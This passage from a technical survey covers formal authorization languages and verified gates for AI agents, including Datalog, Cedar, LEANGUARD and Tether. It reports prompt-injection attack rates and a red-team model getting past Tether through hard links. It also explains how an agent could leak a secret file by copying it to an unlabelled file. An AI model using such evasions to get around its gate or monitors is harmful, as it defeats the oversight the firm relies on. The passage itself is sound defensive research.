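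Bipolar pairs force the program to consider rules together. Halpern and Weissman give two policies as an example:

Happy(alice) → Permitted(alice, cry)
¬Happy(alice) → Permitted(alice, cry)

If the environment contains nothing about Alice's mood, neither policy alone gives her permission, but the two together do, because she is either happy or not. With many such pairs, a program may have to try a huge number of combinations.

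### Loosening the four restrictions

The full language lets each rule contain one bipolar literal. The program combines two rules by resolution, which cancels a bipolar pair and joins the remaining alternatives into a new rule. In the example about Alice, only Permitted(alice, cry) remains. If each of the two rules had one bipolar literal, the new rule has none, so the program can't combine it further.

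If a rule contains two bipolar literals, resolution might never end. Suppose Alice may play, and the boss of anyone who may play may also play. Resolution produces a rule about Alice's boss, then one about her boss's boss, and so on forever.

Lithium also relaxes the other restrictions, and the running time becomes quadratic in the length of the rules. Unconstrained variables multiply this time by a factor that depends on m, the number of names in the facts. The factor is m if each literal has at most one unconstrained variable, as in the payment rule. Otherwise it is m²ᵏ, where k is the largest number of unconstrained variables in any rule. Halpern and Weissman expect k to be below three in practice and consider the resulting time reasonable. But with k = 2 and 1,000 names, the factor is 10¹², so the worst-case time is reasonable only for small sets of records.

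Equality remains a problem for rules like R4. A rule that permits a large payment with two different approvers has the condition ¬(a = b). When we write the rule as a list of alternatives, this condition becomes a = b, which Lithium forbids. Halpern and Weissman's remedy is to store a count in the environment instead of the individual facts. The office's payment system could count the approvers itself and record TwoApprovers(p17).

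Definitions are a common source of extra bipolar literals. In another of their examples, a video store lets adult members send questions to its helpdesk. "Adult" means over 21 in New York and over 18 in Alaska, and a member can be regular, gold or platinum. Adult and Member are both bipolar in the helpdesk rule because the environment defines them. Replacing each defined term with its definitions turns the one rule into 2 × 3 = 6 rules without bipolar literals.

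Each defined term multiplies the number of rules. In the US Social Security and medical-privacy rules that Halpern and Weissman examined, a policy typically had fewer than three defined terms, with fewer than five clauses for each, so such a policy expands into at most 16 rules. The program can often discard most of them. For example, the New York definition doesn't apply to a customer in Alaska.

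Rule sets that mix permissions and prohibitions need a different remedy, because the two kinds of rule can together imply facts about the world. This is how Alice the student got permission to nap. Halpern and Weissman find these implied facts in advance and add them to the environment. The program can then look for a permission using only the permissions, and likewise for prohibitions. If no rule has Permitted among its conditions, n rules require at most n² added facts.

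They recommend first showing these facts to whoever wrote the rules. For example, R1 and the auditor rule imply that no auditor is external if any file is secret. If the firm does employ external auditors, it should correct the rules instead of adding this conclusion to the environment. Once the environment contains all the implied facts and is itself consistent, the whole rule set is consistent too.

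Halpern and Weissman tested Lithium on policies they collected from libraries, including the Library of Congress, and from US legislation. All of the policies fit Lithium once definitions and mixed rules were treated this way, although Halpern and Weissman add that this proves nothing about other policies.

R3 does not fit. As a list of alternatives it is

¬Delegates(x,y) ∨ ¬Delegates(y,z) ∨ Delegates(x,z),

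and all three literals are bipolar. Replacing Delegates by its definition doesn't help, because the definition contains Delegates again.

### Datalog: deriving facts until nothing new follows

Datalog handles R3 easily. Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, describe it as a database query language based on logic programming. A rule has the form

H ← B₁, …, Bₙ,

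where H and each Bᵢ are atoms without function symbols. It means that H is true, for any values of the variables, if B₁ to Bₙ are all true. H is the head of the rule and the rest is its body.

Most versions also require rules to be safe, meaning that every variable in the head must occur in the body. The auditor rule MaySend(f,r) ← Auditor(r) is unsafe, because nothing in the body determines which files f can stand for. Krötzsch notes in *Modern Datalog* that an unsafe rule's result can change when somebody mentions a new object in an unrelated place. Adding File(f) to the body makes the auditor rule safe.

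In Datalog, R3 is

Delegates(x,z) ← Delegates(x,y), Delegates(y,z).

Suppose the records contain delegations from Ana to Ben, from Ben to Chen, and from Chen to Dora. Bottom-up evaluation applies the rule in rounds.

1. In the first round, Ana to Ben and Ben to Chen give Delegates(ana,chen). Ben to Chen and Chen to Dora give Delegates(ben,dora).
2. In the second round, Ana to Ben and Ben to Dora give Delegates(ana,dora).
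3. In the third round, every match gives a fact that the program already has, so it stops.

The result is six facts. The process must end because the rules never create new names, and there are only 16 possible facts about who delegated to whom among four people. The program can apply the rules in any order and get the same result.

The same computation answers the entailment question for facts of this kind. Every derived fact is true in every structure that satisfies the rules and the records, and the derived facts make up such a structure. An atom such as Delegates(ana,dora) therefore follows from the rules and records exactly when the program derives it. The gate gets the same answer whether or not it treats the records as complete.

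### Why Datalog is cheaper than the Bernays–Schönfinkel class

A plain Datalog rule is a sentence of the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, since it has only universal quantifiers and no function symbols. It is also a Horn clause with exactly one unnegated atom. (R1 is a Horn clause too, but it has no unnegated atom, so it can't be a plain Datalog rule.)

Grounding any fixed set of universal rules, including Datalog rules, produces a number of instances that is polynomial in the size of the records. For general universal rules, a propositional solver may then have to search through combinations of truth values. Datalog rules don't require this search, and Krötzsch gives a method that evaluates the grounded rules in time linear in their total length.

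Datalog therefore has polynomial data complexity, but its combined complexity is EXPTIME-complete. As in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, predicates with many arguments are to blame. If the facts are Bit(0) and Bit(1), the single rule

Number(x₁,…,x₂₀) ← Bit(x₁), …, Bit(x₂₀).

produces more than a million facts, one for each 20-digit binary number. The proof that exponential time is unavoidable encodes a Turing machine's run, as Lewis's proof did, and Krötzsch refers readers to Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues (2001), in *Complexity and expressive power of logic programming*, for the details.

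### Recursion and negation

Datalog is not a fragment of first-order logic, although each plain rule is a first-order sentence. As a first-order sentence, R3 is also true in a structure where everybody has delegated to everybody. Datalog keeps only the smallest set of facts that satisfies the rules, so Delegates contains exactly the pairs connected by a chain of recorded delegations. No first-order formula about the recorded delegations can define this relation, which is called reachability. A formula can describe chains of any fixed length, but covering every length this way would take an infinitely long formula.

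Plain Datalog is monotonic, meaning that extra facts can add conclusions but never remove any (Krötzsch 2019, *Knowledge Graphs*). It therefore can't check whether a database has an even number of entries. It also can't express R2, "block the payment if nobody has approved it", as a test, because R2 has to stop applying when an approval arrives.

Datalog with negation can. In a rule body, "not A" is true if the program can't derive A, which is the closed-world assumption. R2 then takes two rules:

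HasApprover(p) ← Approved(a,p)
DenyPay(p) ← Payment(p), not HasApprover(p)

R4 works in the same way, if the language has a built-in test for whether two names differ:

TwoApprovers(p) ← Approved(a,p), Approved(b,p), a ≠ b
DenyPay(p) ← Payment(p), Large(p), not TwoApprovers(p)

Combining "not" with recursion can leave a rule set without a definite answer. Suppose people may approve payments if they audit somebody who may not:

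MayApprove(x) ← Audits(x,y), not MayApprove(y).

If Ana and Ben audit each other, one solution lets only Ana approve payments and another lets only Ben. The rule gives no reason to prefer either solution. *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* (2013) shows the simplest form of this pattern with the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p".

The usual remedy is to allow only stratified rule sets. Becker, in *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies*, defines these as follows. It must be possible to give each predicate a whole number, its level, so that for every rule

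- a predicate in the body without "not" has a level no higher than the head's, and
- a predicate in the body after "not" has a level strictly lower than the head's.

The rules for R2 can be stratified by giving HasApprover level 0 and DenyPay level 1. The program then finds every payment with an approver before it looks for payments without one. The auditing rule can't be stratified, because MayApprove would need a lower level than itself. R3 is recursive but can be stratified because it has no "not". Palumbo and colleagues note that stratified Datalog always terminates with a single result and keeps Datalog's polynomial data complexity.

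### Binder, SecPAL and DKAL

A firm often relies on statements from other organisations, such as a supplier's list of its own employees. Several authorization languages extended Datalog to handle such statements.

DeTreville (2002), in *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language*, added the word "says". Each organisation signs its statements with a cryptographic key, and the recipient's program marks each imported statement with the name of its source. Suppose Kline's employer, a supplier, sends the office a signed statement that Lee works there. The office's program stores it as

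supplier says Employee(lee).

This has no effect until the office writes a rule that uses it, for example

External(x) ← supplier says Employee(x).

A statement of trust is thus an ordinary rule that anyone can read. Organisations can sign and exchange rules as well as facts. Binder keeps Datalog's polynomial running time because a program can translate "says" into an extra argument, as in Employee(supplier,lee). For this reason, Binder does not let one "says" contain another. DeTreville warns that a language with unlimited nesting would soon become undecidable.

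Binder has no negation, and it denies access unless the program can derive a permission. Nobody can therefore gain access by withholding a statement, as a loan applicant could gain approval by hiding a bad credit report. But a new statement can't cancel an old permission, so Binder needs a separate way to revoke permissions. DeTreville considered expiry dates, a requirement that some statements be fresh, and a stored record of whether a statement is still valid.

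Becker, Fournet and Gordon (2006), in *SecPAL*, added finer control over delegation. The statement

Firm says Ana can say₀ x is an approver

means that the firm accepts Ana's word on who is an approver. The subscript 0 stops Ana from passing this authority on, whereas ∞ would let her. In two earlier languages, XrML and Delegation Logic, she could get around such a limit. She would declare that every deputy is an approver and then let Chen decide who is a deputy. SecPAL blocks this because the limit also applies to every condition used in deriving the result.

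SecPAL also lets rules compare dates, numbers and file paths. Earlier languages had to restrict such comparisons severely to remain decidable. Becker and colleagues instead require every variable in a comparison to also occur elsewhere in the rule. Those variables all have values by the time the program reaches the comparison, so it only has to compare known values, such as two dates. They proved that answering a query takes polynomial time in the number of plain facts and the length of the names in them.

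SecPAL allows "not" only in the final query, which keeps negation out of recursive rules. For instance, a bank manager may authorize a payment if the query "is a manager, and is not the person who initiated this payment" succeeds. The program finishes all recursive derivations before it evaluates the "not". It works backwards from the query because the signed statements can differ between requests and most of what they imply is irrelevant. It keeps a table of the subqueries it has already tried, so recursive rules don't make it loop forever.

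Gurevich and Neeman's *DKAL* builds on SecPAL and bases its language on existential fixed-point logic, which adds Datalog-style recursion to the part of first-order logic with only existential quantifiers. Every statement in SecPAL is in effect a broadcast, whereas a statement in DKAL has an addressee, who learns only that the sender said it and needs a further rule to accept it as true. For example, suppose people can buy alcohol at 18 in one state and at 21 in the neighbouring state. An agency in the first state can address an 18-year-old's permit only to that state's wine shops, and the agency is then not liable if a shop across the border accepts the permit.

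DKAL also allows statements about statements, such as "Ana said that Ben said that Chen is an approver". The nesting that DeTreville avoided is affordable here because Gurevich and Neeman measure its cost. For a policy and query of total length ℓ, the running time is bounded by a polynomial in

ℓ^(δ+w),

where δ is the greatest depth of nesting and w is the largest number of variables in any statement or in the query. If both stay small, the time is polynomial in ℓ, even when the rules grow in number.

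### Is an action forbidden or just not permitted?

Datalog doesn't allow negated conclusions, and languages such as Binder deny any action that no rule permits. Halpern and Weissman object that real policies distinguish forbidden actions from unregulated ones. Apple's terms of sale for iTunes, for example, explicitly forbid some actions and do not mention others. A language that can only grant permissions cannot express this distinction, so it gives two organisations no useful way to look for conflicts when they merge their rules.

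Other languages represent prohibitions with a second predicate. Becker and colleagues suggest recording what people cannot do and then asking

Alice says x can read f, not (Alice says x cannot read f).

FORGE has separate Allow and Deny predicates. If the program derives neither for an action, that action is unregulated, so a Datalog program can distinguish unregulated actions from allowed and denied ones.

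Halpern and Weissman objected to one such design, the Flexible Authorization Framework of Sushil Jajodia and colleagues, partly because it relies on the closed-world assumption, which lets people benefit from hiding facts. Deny rules bring that problem back even without "not", so Binder's guarantee no longer holds. If a rule denies access to secret files, hiding the fact that a file is secret removes the denial.

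Their other objection was that the framework relies on its users to write a rule for settling conflicts, such as "if an action is both permitted and forbidden, it is forbidden". They would rather detect the conflict and have whoever wrote the rules correct them. That is good advice before deployment, but a gate checking a request has to decide immediately. It can deny the request and also report the conflict.

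Adding a Deny predicate doesn't fully replace negation. Datalog treats Allow and Deny as unrelated predicates, so no set of rules for them is ever contradictory. This avoids the strange inference that let Alice nap, but it also means a satisfiability test can't reveal a conflict between permissions and denials. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that Lithium's negation is useful for analysing merged policies, and that no other policy language they compared has it.

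Halpern and Weissman concede that Lithium usually can't express recursive rules, which base one permission on others. An example is a babysitter's rule that Alice may do whatever both her parents permit. They suggest a hybrid of Lithium and Datalog as future work. The office needs R3 as soon as authority passes through more than one person, so its gate would have to use Datalog. The gate could then detect when a particular request is both allowed and denied, but it could not rule out such conflicts in advance.

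## How can a rule set be analysed before an agent runs under it?

The firm's rule writers would rather find a conflict before the agent starts work than when a request triggers it. They may also want to know whether a rule is redundant, whether an edit changed what the agent may do, and whether the rules could permit something the firm wants to prevent. These are all satisfiability problems, which a solver can always answer if the rule language is restricted enough.

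### Turning the author's questions into formulas

Suppose every rule is either a permission or a prohibition, and let m(r) be a formula that is true when rule r matches a request. If the gate decides as Cedar does, a rule set P with permissions p₁ to pₖ and prohibitions q₁ to qₗ allows a request exactly when this formula is true:

Allow(P) = (m(p₁) ∨ … ∨ m(pₖ)) ∧ ¬(m(q₁) ∨ … ∨ m(qₗ))

The request and the records are both unknown. The solver looks for any combination of the two that satisfies the condition on the right.

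| Question | Condition to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Can rule r ever apply? | m(r) |
| Do permission p and prohibition q ever conflict? | m(p) ∧ m(q) |
| Would removing rule r change anything? | Allow(P) and Allow(P without r) have different truth values |
| Did an edit change what the agent may do? | Allow(old) and Allow(new) have different truth values |
| Did an edit allow anything new? | Allow(new) ∧ ¬Allow(old) |
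| Can P ever permit a bad outcome B? | Allow(P) ∧ B |

The answer is yes if the solver finds a solution, which the author can read as an example, and no if there is none.

R1 and the permission to send auditors every file conflict only if there is a secret file and an external auditor. An analyst who tests m(p) ∧ m(q) doesn't have to assume that these exist, because the solver searches for both. It returns a request to send a secret file to an external auditor. The gate would block every such email, because prohibitions override permissions. The last row of the table confirms this. Allow(P) includes the condition ¬(Secret(f) ∧ External(r)), so Allow(P) ∧ Secret(f) ∧ External(r) has no solution.

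A redundant prohibition may still be worth keeping. If the only permission covers internal recipients, removing R1 changes nothing today, but R1 will matter once somebody adds the permission for auditors.

### What a Cedar rule can contain

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language that they designed so that a solver could answer such questions. A Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid". It then says which principals (the people or programs making requests), actions and resources it covers, and may add further conditions. R1 and R2 could look like this:

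```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { resource.secret && context.recipient.external };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource has approver };
```

The context holds details of the request, in this case the recipient. The condition "resource has approver" is true if the payment's record contains an approver, so R2 no longer needs a quantifier. For R4, the firm could record a first and a second approver and require them to be different people.

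Cedar represents people, files and payments as entities, which have attributes and can have parents. For example, a user can belong to a team and a document to a folder. The parent links form a hierarchy without cycles, and "x in y" is true if x is y or has y as an ancestor. The records supplied to Cedar already list all of an entity's ancestors, so evaluating "in" only takes a lookup.

The firm could express R3 through the hierarchy by making each person a child of whoever delegated to them. But there is only one hierarchy, so if Ana belongs to the finance team and has delegated to Ben, Ben also counts as a member of the team. The hierarchy also can't represent Ana and Ben delegating to each other.

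Cedar has no general loops, and a rule can't define a new relation for other rules to use, so evaluation always ends and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Evaluation usually takes time proportional to the length of the rules, although comparing sets can make it quadratic.

Cedar treats a rule that causes an error as not matching, which is safe for a permission but dangerous for a prohibition. Suppose the agent proposes sending the payroll file to Kline, and the firm has no record of Kline. Cedar can't look up whether Kline is external, so R1 does not take effect, and a general permission to send files would allow the email.

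A validator catches many errors in the rules before the agent runs. The firm provides a schema that lists the types of entities, their attributes and which attributes are optional. The validator rejects any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. But the validator can't guarantee that a particular recipient, such as Kline, has a record, so the gate should refuse requests that mention recipients without one.

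### Translating the rules without quantifiers

Cedar's analyser translates the rules into a formula for an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a propositional solver with procedures for numbers, strings, sets and similar data. The principal, resource and context become unknown constants. Attributes and ancestors become unknown functions, so ancestors(x) stands for the set of x's ancestors. A solution to the formula describes one request and the records it would need.

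These function symbols don't make the problem undecidable, because formulas without quantifiers mention only a fixed list of expressions.

The hierarchy causes a difficulty, which Cutler and colleagues illustrate with two teams:

```
Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"
```

This condition can never be true, because the hierarchy has no cycles. But the solver only has an unknown function called ancestors, so it can make B an ancestor of A and A an ancestor of B. The analyser would then report a problem that can't occur. The obvious remedy is to add two axioms, one against cycles and one for transitivity:

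∀t ¬(t ∈ ancestors(t))
∀t∀u (u ∈ ancestors(t) → ancestors(u) ⊆ ancestors(t))

These bring quantifiers back, and the combined problem is undecidable. In practice the solver may time out or return "unknown".

Cedar instead grounds the axioms, but only for the entities that the rules under analysis can look at. Cutler and colleagues call this set the footprint. It contains every expression in the rules that refers to an entity. For the two teams it is just A and B, which gives four useful instances:

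1. ¬(A ∈ ancestors(A))
2. ¬(B ∈ ancestors(B))
3. B ∈ ancestors(A) → ancestors(B) ⊆ ancestors(A)
4. A ∈ ancestors(B) → ancestors(A) ⊆ ancestors(B)

Suppose teams A and B are each an ancestor of the other. By instance 3, every ancestor of B is an ancestor of A. Since A is an ancestor of B, A is an ancestor of itself, which contradicts instance 1. The instances therefore rule out the false alarm, and the formula still has no quantifiers.

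A footprint can also contain entities that the rules don't name. For the condition "principal in resource.readers", it consists of the principal, the resource and the resource's group of readers, whichever entities those are. The number of instances therefore depends on the length of the rules, not on how many people work at the firm. It grows roughly with the square of the number of expressions like "resource.readers".

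The solver can still put cycles among entities outside the footprint. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) shows how to repair them. In one example, a rule lets all users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the rule denies every request. The solver finds a course that users may take, but it also makes an unrelated category, "All", its own ancestor. The analyser keeps the ancestors of entities in the footprint and deletes those of all other entities. This breaks the cycle without changing the rule's result, which does not depend on the ancestors of "All". The rule's author gets a small example that could really occur, in which Alice takes the course "Lean 101".

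### What the answers guarantee

Theorem 4.2 of Cutler and colleagues covers the comparison of two conditions, e₁ and e₂, that the validator has accepted. Let φ be the formula that e₁ is true exactly when e₂ is true. The theorem states that

¬φ together with the footprint's instances of the axioms

is unsatisfiable if and only if e₁ and e₂ are both true or both untrue on every well-formed input that fits the schema. "Untrue" includes the case where a condition causes an error.

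The analysis is sound, which here means that if the solver finds no difference between the conditions, there is none. It is also complete, meaning that any difference the solver finds occurs for some possible request and set of records.

Cedar's documentation states the same pair of guarantees for each analysis. Some analyses concern individual rules, such as whether a rule ever matches or whether two rules can match the same request. Others compare the decisions of whole rule sets, such as whether two rule sets ever allow the same request. To check whether its rules ever allow sending secret files to external recipients, the firm can write a second rule set that permits only that and test it against the real one.

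All these guarantees depend on the records containing every entity the request and the rules refer to. A proof that no secret file can go to an external recipient therefore doesn't cover the email to Kline if Kline has no record. The analyser also can't use facts about the firm that the schema can't express, so it may return an external auditor as an example even if no auditor is external.

Cutler and colleagues describe a faulty edit to the rules of a to-do list application. One rule let all users create lists and view the lists they owned, and another forbade interns from creating lists. The edit replaced both with a single permission that excluded interns. The analyser returned an intern's request to view his own lists, which the old rules allowed but the new one denied because the exclusion covered viewing as well as creating. Restricting the exclusion to creating lists fixed the mistake.

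### Speed, and Cedar's use for agents

Cutler and colleagues measured how long Cedar takes to decide a request, using a document-sharing application modelled on Google Drive. For each size of the application, they generated 200 random sets of records and tested 500 requests against each, with all rules and records in memory. The median decision took 4.0 microseconds with five users, groups, documents and folders, and 5.0 microseconds with 50. Over the same range, Rego, a popular language based on Datalog, rose from 76 to 676 microseconds. Rego had to compute indirect group membership for each request, and it scales much better if the application does this beforehand.

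They also timed the analysis of a routine edit to three applications. The edit replaced each rule that listed several actions with a separate rule for each action, and the analyser had to confirm that the old and new rules were equivalent. The median times over 50 runs, including translation and solving, were 45 milliseconds for document sharing, 61 for a model of GitHub and 120 for the to-do list. In a second version, the team added a new action below one of the listed actions in the hierarchy, which the old rules covered and the edited ones did not. Finding the difference took 55 to 134 milliseconds, partly because the analyser calls the solver once for each action.

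These rule sets were small. The analysis includes propositional satisfiability, so its running time could still grow exponentially on a large or difficult rule set. But the rule author has to wait for it only when the rules change, and it never delays the agent.

In 2024 the proof of Theorem 4.2 existed only on paper, and the team was still working on a version in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks those proofs. Torlak now reports Lean proofs for the translation of rules, the combination of rules into a decision, the footprint's instances and the construction of examples. These cover the whole analysis except the SMT solver, so a bug in the solver could still produce a wrong answer. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar written in Lean, but companies run a version written in Rust. The developers compare the two on large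 numbers of random inputs.

The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. They have also made new analyses quick to verify, and proving five analyses that an AWS service uses took one working day. On eight example applications, the Lean version took less than 20 milliseconds to generate a query and less than 40 to solve it. It found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

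AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes using these tools to help people write rules for Amazon's agent gate. An author can write a rule in English, and the service proposes a Cedar version and validates it against the descriptions of the agent's tools. It then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that permit too much, permit too little or can never apply. The service has a separate language, Dogwood, for conditions on earlier actions in a session, which Cedar cannot access.

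### Why recursive Datalog can't have such an analyser

Cutler and colleagues point out that equivalence is undecidable for Datalog, which would make a similar analyser for Rego difficult to build. Two recursive rules show where the problem comes from:

Linked(x,y) ← Delegates(x,u), ReportsTo(u,y)
Linked(x,y) ← Delegates(x,u), Linked(u,v), ReportsTo(v,y)

The rules link two people if a path between them consists of some number of delegations followed by the same number of reporting lines. If we treat the names of the relations as letters, the rules act as a grammar whose words are the paths they accept. Rules of this shape can encode any context-free grammar, the kind that defines the syntax of most programming languages.

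Two such rule sets are equivalent exactly when their grammars produce the same words. If a word belongs to only one grammar, the rule sets give different results on a chain of records that spells that word. No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars produce the same words, so none can decide whether two Datalog rule sets are equivalent.

Even when equivalence is undecidable, a program that tests two rule sets on larger and larger sets of records will eventually find any difference between them, though it can't confirm that there is none. Equivalence is decidable if the rules use neither recursion nor negation, because each rule set then unfolds into a finite list of conjunctive queries.

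Cedar has only one transitive relation, the built-in hierarchy. A rule can test whether Ben is below Ana in that hierarchy, but it can't define a second transitive relation like Linked. The firm has to choose between writing rules that need such a relation and being able to compare every version of its rules automatically.

### LEANGUARD: proving that the gate applies its rules correctly

Rule writers who need features Cedar lacks, such as recursion, running totals or conditions on earlier actions, can write the rules in Lean and prove facts about them. They may not find a proof, but Lean's kernel can reliably check any proof they do find.

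Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind. It has permissions, prohibitions and a third kind of rule, the requirement, which must hold whenever it applies. R2 would be a requirement. The gate allows a call exactly when

- at least one permission is true,
- every requirement that applies is true,
- no prohibition that applies is true, and
- no relevant condition has caused an error.

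The last condition makes LEANGUARD stricter than Cedar. If the firm has no record of Kline and R1 causes an error, LEANGUARD blocks the email.

Sankar and colleagues separately defined the meaning of the rules in temporal logic. They then proved that the gate's program gives the answer this definition requires for every policy and every history of actions. Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything while the agent runs.

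This theorem rules out bugs in the evaluator but doesn't show that the policy is good. It would still hold if the firm forgot to include R1. Facts about what a policy permits need separate proofs. For a policy template used against prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues proved that every allowed call uses a reviewed tool and has authority for each of its effects. They also proved that any allowed call that needs approval carries an unused confirmation.

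The gate was tested on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. The policies had 45 rules for 43 tools and took up 583 lines of Lean. Without the gate, five language models made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed the database. With it they made none, but the design guarantees this because the gate only runs calls that its policy allows, so the test is more informative about the gate's effect on legitimate work. The agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the gate and 70.9 percent with it when the gate explained each refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

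On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because the policy in this test let agents read data but not change it. On the telecom tasks, which rarely required changing data, the legitimate success rate stayed at 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

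Lean can also suggest a correction to a blocked call. It tries a short list of changes to the call's arguments and returns one only if it can prove that the policy allows the changed call. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend 70 more, Lean could suggest 40 instead. Sankar and colleagues tested this on recorded refusals after the experiments had ended. Lean repaired 88 of the 252 refused calls that a change of arguments might have fixed, in a median of 2 milliseconds.

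The guarantee depends on several parts that no proof covers. An adapter has to report the contents of the firm's databases correctly. People have to check the rules, which a language model drafted from the written policies. Something also has to turn a customer's reply into a record of consent. A language model did this in the τ²-bench tests and sometimes got the record wrong, in one case leaving out the customer's payment limit.

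### Tether: proving what no sequence of actions can do

Checking requests one at a time can miss a leak that takes several steps. Suppose the office agent copies the payroll file into notes.txt and then sends notes.txt to Kline. The new file has no secret label, so R1 does not block the email. Cedar's analyser wouldn't find the problem either, because it considers a single request and takes the labels as given.

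Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built Tether, a gate that tracks labels from one action to the next, for agents that type commands into a terminal. The text of a command may not reveal which files it will read, so Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests. It translates what it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

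Each file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. A copy gets a label at least as high as the original's, so notes.txt would become Secret too. The agent also has a label, which records the most confidential data it has read.

To analyse a policy, its author describes a starting state and a bad state, then tries to prove that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, leads from the first to the second. For example, the author might try to show that an agent that starts with a label no higher than Sensitive can never reach Secret. The proof is by induction on the number of actions.

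1. At the start, the agent's label is at most Sensitive.
2. Only two kinds of action can raise it: reading data on the machine and receiving data from the network. The new label is the higher of the agent's old label and the label of the data.
3. The policy denies both kinds of action if the data is secret. If the agent's label is at most Sensitive before an allowed action, it is therefore at most Sensitive afterwards.

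Padon and colleagues checked their Paxos invariant in the same way, but with a solver. In Tether, a language model writes the proof and Lean's kernel checks it. The kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so the model's mistakes can't produce a false guarantee. If the claim is false, the model can propose a sequence of actions that reaches the bad state, and Lean checks that instead. If the model finds neither a valid proof nor such a sequence, the author still doesn't know whether the policy is safe. Lean can't check whether the claim is the one the author had in mind, so somebody still has to read it carefully.

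Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy with 24 rules. Two of them are that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model, and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7 percent). An LLM-based monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless sessions. These figures somewhat favour Tether, because the test left out attacks that Tether can't model, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. They also refined the policy on sessions from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

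Some of the false alarms come from how Tether observes the agent. A command that searches every file on the machine for a word also opens the secret files. Tether has to treat them as read, even if nothing from them appears in the result.

The proofs apply to the 11 kinds of action and assume that Tether identifies each action correctly. Users have to trust the program that identifies them, along with the operating system, the recording of system calls, the network proxy and Lean. Sistla and colleagues tested the identification step with randomly generated commands and with another language model that tried to get around the gate. The first version let 40 percent of that model's attacks through. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, none of the attacks succeeded.

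## How are rules about past actions and running totals checked?

Whether an action breaks R5 or R6 depends on what happened before it. If the firm's daily cap is 500, a payment of 200 to Kline is allowed unless the agent has already paid Kline more than 300 that day. Sending the menu to Ana is allowed unless an administrator has revoked the agent's access. To check such rules, a gate needs some record of earlier events. Even with a perfect record, there are rules about sequences that no gate can enforce.

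### Which rules about sequences can a gate enforce?

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats a policy as a set of permitted action sequences, which may continue forever. A policy is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning, a "bad prefix", after which nothing can make the sequence comply. R6 and R5 are both safety properties, because an email sent after a revocation permanently violates R6, and the payment that takes Kline's total past the cap permanently violates R5.

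"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property. Suppose the agent pays Kline and then acts forever without confirming. The sequence breaks the rule, but a violation is never certain along the way, because the agent could still confirm at the next step.

Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through always comply with the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence that complies. No gate can be both for the confirmation rule, because it can't take back a payment that it has allowed. The agent may never confirm an allowed payment, but a gate that blocks the payment might obstruct an agent that was about to confirm.

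The general proof works the same way. If a policy is not a safety property, some forbidden sequence has no bad prefix, so each of its prefixes also begins a permitted sequence. A transparent gate has to allow every step, because the agent might still be following a permitted sequence. It therefore lets the whole forbidden sequence through.

This argument works only if soundness means that the whole sequence complies. Ray's formal definition requires only that no bad prefix occur. Under that definition, a gate that allows everything would count as sound for the confirmation rule, which has no bad prefixes.

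Earlier work on enforcement studied edit automata, which can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both. Ray's gate can't do this, because it has to decide on each action when the agent proposes it. The firm can get much of the same protection by requiring the confirmation to come before the payment, which is a safety property and one a gate can enforce.

### Writing R6 in temporal logic

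Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time to first-order logic. Its formulas describe a log, which is a series of states with timestamps. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking*, give a version with these operators, among others:

- □φ means that φ is true now and at every later point.
- ⧫φ means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier point.
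- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ", means that ψ is or was true at some point, and φ has been true at every point after it.

A subscript can limit the time. If the log counts hours, ⧫₍₀,₂₄₎φ means that φ was true within roughly the last day. R6 needs no time limit:

□∀f∀r (Send(f,r) → ¬⧫∃x Revoke(x)).

Send(f,r) is true at the moment the agent sends f to r, and Revoke(x) at the moment administrator x revokes its access. This version makes every revocation permanent. If administrators can also restore access, the firm can write

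□∀f∀r (Send(f,r) → ¬((¬∃y Restore(y)) S ∃x Revoke(x))).

The gate can check "φ since ψ" without rereading the log for each email by storing one true-or-false value and updating it after each event. This works because "φ since ψ" is true now exactly when ψ is true now, or when φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous point. A rule that treats each file or person separately needs a table of such values, and a rule with a time limit also needs timestamps.

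R5 can't be expressed in this version of the logic, which has no operator for adding up an unlimited number of payments. A formula can add only a fixed number of amounts. For example, it can forbid any three payments to one recipient in a day from totaling more than 500.

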